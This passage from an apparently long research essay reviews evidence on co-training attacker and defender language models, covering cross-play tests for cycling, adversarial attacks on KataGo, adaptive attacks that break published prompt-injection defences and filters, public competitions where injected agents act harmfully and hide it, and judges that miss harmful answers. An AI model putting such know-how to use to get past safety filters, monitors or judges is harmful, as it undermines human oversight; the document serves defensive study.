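Most runs are also too short to rule out a slow cycle. Self-RedTeam trains for a few hours, and Paulus and colleagues stopped each run at 1,000 steps or 48 hours. *AgentSafeEvo* trains for 120 reinforcement learning steps. In the product game with a step size of 0.01, one cycle takes about 628 steps, so a 120-step run would cover less than a fifth of it, and one player could gain throughout. Steps in language-model training aren't comparable with these, and nobody knows how long a red-teaming cycle would take.

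The most direct recent measurement comes from Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write programs for the game. In each round, the model repeatedly modified programs to find one that beat the winners of earlier rounds. The language model itself didn't learn, but its programs improved through selection.

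Programs developed against a single opponent were narrow specialists. Together they could beat or draw with 283 of 294 human-written programs, but the average program beat only about 28%. Kumar and colleagues found that training against the last ten winners, instead of only the latest one, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the programs by 77%. The programs also became better all-round players over successive rounds.

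This shows that self-play driven by a language model can cycle and that keeping old opponents greatly reduces the cycling. It doesn't show how often red teaming cycles. A Core War program's code is fixed before the battle starts, while a defender receives the attack before it responds.

### Solving a red-teaming game with populations

*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of PSRO to red teaming. Both sides used a 3-billion-parameter language model, though the attacker had extra training on examples of harmful conversations. Each conversation had three rounds. The first attack came from an existing dataset, and the attacker model wrote the next two after seeing the defender's replies.

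In each iteration, Ma and colleagues trained a new attacker against a mixture of past defenders, and a new defender against a mixture of past attackers. They then tested the new models against the opposing population and recalculated the best mixtures. A separate model scored how harmful each exchange was, and training also rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from its predecessors' attacks.

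The researchers also measured exploitability, summed over both sides. The total, in units of the harmfulness score, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 over 15 iterations. That is much closer to an equilibrium, but the measurement depends on how good a response they could find. If there is a successful attack they didn't find in training, the true exploitability is higher.

Ma and colleagues tested attackers and defenders from different iterations against each other. The table gives the approximate attack success rates for the first and last models:

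| | Untrained defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 40% | Near 0% |
| Final attacker | 70% | 10% |

Both sides improved. A developer who tested only the current pair would see the rate fall from 40% to 10% and could miss how much stronger the attacker had become.

The populations also exposed weaknesses in models trained against a fixed opponent. A defender trained against one fixed attacker beat it easily, with an average harmfulness score of −9.65 (negative scores mean safe), but scored +7.43 against an attacker from the population method. An attacker trained against one fixed defender scored +10.02 against it but −6.90 against one from the population method.

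These results support training against opponents that change, but they don't isolate the benefit of keeping a population. The comparison models faced fixed opponents, so a single attacker and defender trained together might have done as well. A fair test would give the population and the single pair the same number of exchanges and the same bonus for varied attacks.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that red teaming has the shape of a spinning top, because the variance of the payoffs rose and then fell during training. That pattern is weak evidence of cycles, because it could appear even if each result depended only on the attacker's skill minus the defender's. The variance would rise when the models' skills spread out and fall when they became more alike. To find the cyclic part, the researchers would need to subtract the effect of skill and examine what remained.

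Their convergence proof has a similar limit, because it assumes that each side can train a nearly exact best response and that the bonus for variety fades to zero. For a language model, finding the best possible attack is an unsolved search problem.

### Testing every attacker against every defender

A flat win rate between the current attacker and defender can mean that both have stopped changing, that both are improving equally, or that they are cycling through the same strategies. Comparing each model with the opponent's previous version isn't enough to tell which is happening either. The table gives invented attack success rates for two training runs, one in which both sides steadily improve and one in which they return to the same strategies every three checkpoints.

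| Pairing | Steady progress | Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and defender from the same checkpoint | 30% | 30% |
| Attacker one checkpoint newer | 60% | 60% |
| Defender one checkpoint newer | 10% | 10% |
| Attacker two checkpoints newer | 75% | 10% |
| Defender two checkpoints newer | 5% | 60% |
| Attacker three checkpoints newer | 85% | 30% |
| Defender three checkpoints newer | 2% | 30% |

The two runs look identical when the attacker and defender are less than two checkpoints apart. At larger gaps, the newer defender in the cycling run no longer reliably stops the older attack, which succeeds 60% of the time.

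A full cross-play table would pair every saved attacker with every saved defender. To look for cycles, a researcher can treat the attacker and defender from each checkpoint as a team. Team i's margin over team j is attacker i's success rate against defender j minus attacker j's success rate against defender i.

In both runs, team 2 beats team 1 by 50 points and team 3 beats team 2 by 50. In the first run, which progresses steadily, team 3 also beats team 1, by 75 − 5 = 70 points. In the second, which cycles, team 3 loses to team 1 by 60 − 10 = 50 points. Balduzzi and colleagues' method separates skill from cycles. For the first run, it gives ratings of −40, 0 and 40, with a cyclic remainder of only 10 points. For the second, all three ratings are zero and the whole result is cyclic.

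Published results usually include only part of this table. For example, Paulus and colleagues tested AdvGame's final Qwen attacker with ten attempts per goal. It succeeded on 55.6% of goals against the original model and 11.3% against the final defender, so the defender improved against that attacker. To check for forgetting, they would also need to test the final defender against attackers from the beginning and middle of training.

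The full test takes little compute compared with training. Ten checkpoints of each model make 100 pairs, and 100 attempts per pair makes 10,000 attacks. But with 100 attempts, a success rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so small differences would be unreliable. Chance can also produce apparent cycles. If three teams are equally good and chance decides each match, they form a cycle a quarter of the time. Researchers should therefore count only clear wins and repeat the test on several independent runs.

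Cross-play can also miss weaknesses that no attacker in the run learned to exploit. A researcher could look for these by training a new attacker against each of several frozen defender checkpoints, using the same starting model and budget each time. If the new attackers do equally well against early and late defenders, the defender has not become harder to exploit, even if it beats every attacker from its own training.

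## Whether a defence trained against related attackers holds against strangers

Games give the clearest evidence of how a defender performs against opponents it didn't face in training, because the rules determine the winner and there is no judge to fool.

### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked agents that controlled humanoid robots in simulated sports. Another team had trained these agents by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze one agent, the victim, and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent started from random weights and trained by playing against the victim, without access to the internals of the victim's network. This training took 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's.

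In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of games, while the new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner often fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of games against the new blocker, although it did worse against the ordinary one. The new blocker had therefore been winning because of how the runner reacted to seeing it, not by getting in its way. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

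Retraining the runner cut the new blocker's win rate to about 10%. When Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found another blocker that won at least as often, this time by tripping the runner. But in sumo wrestling, where a player that falls loses, the attack did better than ordinary opponents against only one of three humanoid victims.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

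The simulated athletes played below human level, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture an opponent's group by surrounding it.

The researchers could run KataGo's network on any board position, but their attack didn't use its weights or gradients. Their adversary started from random weights, partly because they assumed a real attacker couldn't copy KataGo's and partly to encourage exploration. It therefore shared no weights with KataGo, but it was trained with much of the same method. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

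The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule about passing stopped this completely. The researchers then trained a second adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how far ahead it searches. At that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% at 10 million visits.

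Amateurs can beat this adversary but have no chance against KataGo, which the adversary beats. The three therefore form a non-transitive cycle, at a skill level where the spinning-top picture of games predicts few such cycles.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates understate how widely the flaw was shared, because the adversary was still planning as if its opponent were KataGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones. Other people have used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

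So different programs trained in similar ways had the same blind spot. An opponent from another developer might not have exposed it either, if that opponent had also learned only to play good Go.

### Three defences for Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the flaw:

- In positional training, KataGo's developer started a small share of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way.
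- In iterated training, the researchers alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself.
- In the third defence, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, in case that design had caused the flaw.

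They then trained adversaries that the defended programs had never faced. Most used new versions of the cyclic attack. The exception was a "gift" attack, which got KataGo to give up two stones needlessly and then exploited a rule against repeating positions.

| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's or the new program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional training, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
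| Positional training, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Positional training, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Iterated training | Last adversary from the same run | 65,536 | 42% |
| Iterated training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Iterated training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The iterated run is the most similar to co-training, and it would have passed the cross-play test for cycling. With enough search, each new defender could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries also beat earlier defenders. Both sides were making lasting progress, yet a separately trained adversary beat the defender in 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

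Even the separately trained adversary was related to those the defender had trained against. It started from an early version of Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had begun with random weights. The defender had trained for nine rounds against other descendants of that adversary, but it couldn't reliably stop this one. The new attacks differed in the size of the ring and the stones inside it, which makes little difference to a human defender.

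### Why self-play missed the flaw

In ordinary self-play, both players judge positions with the same network. If that network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, the ring's owner is unlikely to protect it and the opponent is unlikely to attack it. Few games then end with the ring captured, so the training data contains little evidence of the error. In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, it typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

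An adversary trained only to beat KataGo learns from what happens in those games, so it can keep using a plan to which KataGo assigns almost no chance of winning. Gleave and colleagues make the related point that self-play can settle at an equilibrium where no small change helps either player, while an opponent that starts from random weights can find a very different strategy that wins.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because the new architecture had the same weakness, though they don't rule out a fault in deep learning more generally. A lack of exploration can't be the whole explanation, because the defended programs were trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still failed to generalise to new versions. Training methods that keep a population of opponents, such as PSRO or AlphaStar's league with its exploiters, might do better, but neither Go study tested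 them.

Red teaming differs from ordinary self-play because the two roles have different aims. A language-model attacker is rewarded for making the defender fail, even if both roles share weights, so it is more like an exploiter than like KataGo's self-play opponent. The iterated run is therefore the better comparison, and it suggests that a defender can learn to beat the attackers it trained against without learning a general defence.

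### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Language models have far more possible inputs than Go has legal moves, so a defence has more ways to fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The paper's automated attackers proposed prompts, scored the results and revised the most promising attempts. Some used gradients, some used a language model trained by reinforcement learning, and others used a search in which a language model rewrote successful prompts.

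The table gives the success rates of their automated attacks. The researchers attacked each defence with the method they expected to work best, and the benchmarks vary, so the figures aren't a ranking of the defences.

| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
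| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate filters | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% |
| Hidden checks | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Fixed tests can be very misleading. Meta SecAlign reports that attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against its model 2% of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same setting. Circuit Breakers did better than Self-RedTeam on one set of Llama tests, yet the reinforcement learning attacker succeeded against it on every HarmBench goal.

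Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people. On a subset of the scenarios, they together broke every defence, while the search attack succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people can try many more ideas than one person can, so this doesn't mean that a typical person is a better attacker than the search program.

These results are strong evidence against training on a fixed set of attacks, but weaker evidence against co-training, because the attacks in the three training-based defences didn't keep adapting to the defender. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack used there. Data Sentinel comes closer to co-training because it fine-tunes its detector against attacks designed to evade it. The new attacker still bypassed the detector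 by redefining the task instead of openly replacing it.

The experiments don't vary the attackers' ancestry either, so they can't show whether unrelated attackers were harder to resist than related ones. Researchers could test co-training directly by training the same reinforcement learning attacker against Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and MAGIC. Existing tests give some reason for concern because Self-RedTeam's gains were small against multi-turn attacks from outside its training.

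### Human attackers in a public competition

People are the least related attackers a model can face. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make an AI agent do something harmful, and in most scenarios the agent's final message also had to hide the action.

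Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include early drafts of attacks, so they make the models look safer than a count of broken scenarios would. People found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks.

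The competition was easier than most real attacks because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly what action they needed to cause, though not being able to spread an attack over several turns made it harder.

The organisers then tried a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A defender that resists attacks developed against a weak relative may therefore still fail against attacks that can break a strong, unrelated model.

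Different model families also shared some weaknesses. One template, which presented the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that these weaknesses come from how developers generally train models to follow instructions.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the competition in most months between April and August 2026, with British and American government institutes among the partners.

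### Outside tests of the latest models

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and outside testers have since examined that model and its successors. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with no tie to OpenAI that also worked on the Go attacks, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 withstood the testing, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. This is encouraging, but FAR.AI tested each company's safeguards as a whole, so filters around the model may explain part of the result.

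Gray Swan, the security company behind the public competition, tests new models with jailbreaks that it collects partly from human contestants. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in one attempt at 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chances are 5.7% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even at 0.3%, an attacker making about 230 independent attempts would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

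Government testers have also kept getting past models' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a human red team at the UK's AI Security Institute got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That was in May, before GPT-5.6, but OpenAI had already begun training its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red. Those versions mainly wrote prompt injections, so the training may have done little to protect against jailbreaks. In February, the institute had announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems.

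OpenAI's own held-out tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra are less independent than the outside tests, because OpenAI chose the attackers. Neither set of tests includes an otherwise identical model trained without automated attackers, so they don't show how much of the resistance came from that training.

### What a lower success rate is worth

Defenders can reply that a security measure doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. An attacker's average cost per success is the cost of each attempt divided by its probability of success. At $1 per attempt, lowering the success rate from 8.5% to 0.5% raises that average from about $12 to $200. If 10,000 agents each faced one such attack, the number compromised would fall from 850 to 50.

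*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although the institute's testers still broke every system. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that in 2024 skilled contestants could usually break even the best-defended models within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust. Fredrikson adds that fewer people now have both the skill and the willingness to attack them, which makes attacks harder to carry out but also makes human testing harder to organise.

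The Go defences had similar benefits. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the iterated defender searched more deeply, and more training didn't help the adversary. Wang and colleagues also found that attacking a retrained KataGo took more compute for each percentage point of win rate. But the defenders also needed a lot of compute to find attacks. In the iterated run, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them.

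The average cost per success is less reassuring if an attacker can reuse a discovery. A jailbreak that costs $10,000 to find but works 1,000 times costs $10 per use. The Go expert needed no training run to beat KataGo, because the idea could be learned from the adversary's game records. High discovery costs therefore protect most when attacks have to be tailored to each target, or when the developer can detect and block an attack before it spreads.

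### When the judge shares the players' errors

A judge that shares the defender's blind spots distorts both training and the measured attack success rate (ASR). When the judge misses a harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so training provides no signal to correct the fault. The answer also isn't counted as a successful attack, which lowers the measured ASR.

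Suppose a defender gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks and the judge catches 90% of those answers, so the measured ASR is 18%. After training, the defender gives harmful answers to 12% of attacks, but the judge catches only a quarter of them because most are now of a kind it misses. The measured ASR falls to 3%, a drop of five-sixths, although the true rate of harmful answers has fallen by only two-fifths.

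*TriPlay-RL* trains the judge along with the attacker and defender to try to keep it from falling behind. All three start from Qwen3 models, and training updates them in turn. The defender earns −1 for a response the judge classes as unsafe, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe, helpful answer. To train the judge, several different safety models vote on whether each response is safe, and other models then vote on whether it is useful.

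These votes bring in outside opinions, but they help only to the extent that the voters make different mistakes. If three models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they are all wrong about the same responses, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

As measured by GPT-5.2, an outside judge, the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 22% to 68% against Qwen3-8B, and from 60% to 90% against an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model based on Llama. The attacker had therefore learned more than how to get high scores from its own judge. The 14-billion-parameter defender also improved, with the attack success rate on JailBreakBench falling from 31.5% to 4.6% and little change in its reasoning scores.

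The check on the trained judge is weaker. Its accuracy rose steadily on 3,000 examples, but the researchers kept only those that two automatic labelling methods agreed on, before a final review by experts. This filter removes many of the ambiguous cases where a judge is most likely to fail. It can also leave in examples that both methods mislabelled, unless the experts caught them.

Studies of models as judges give another reason to avoid close relatives. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, finds that every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges did. Hiding the models' names did almost nothing to prevent this, so the judges seem to favour their own kind of answer whether or not it is labelled.

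A judge model's preference for its own answers can extend to those of related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tests judges of text about images and finds a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different Qwen-based models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is hard to detect. A developer who uses one model to write the defender's example answers and a related model to judge the results could therefore get inflated scores.

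However, *UDA* (2025) reports that some models rate their own answers lower than other judges do, with differences ranging from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. A model's high score for its own answer can also be deserved, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with reference judgments of the same answers. All these studies measure opinions about quality, and a judge could prefer its own style and still recognise dangerous instructions. The studies therefore make shared safety errors plausible but don't show how common those errors are.

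Developers can check for such errors by rescoring the same defender answers with judges from other model families. Liu and colleagues similarly trained Self-RedTeam with one judge and tested it with another. For agents, a program can sometimes check directly whether a harmful action took place. Dziemian and colleagues used such checks in most of their scenarios, together with a model that judged whether the agent had concealed the attack.

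People should also read some of the answers that the judge marked as safe. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand, which catches harmless answers wrongly counted as successes but not harmful answers wrongly marked as safe. If people read 300 randomly chosen "safe" answers and find none harmful, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the answers marked safe are harmful. This result applies only to the attacks sampled, so the check would have to be repeated for a new attacker.
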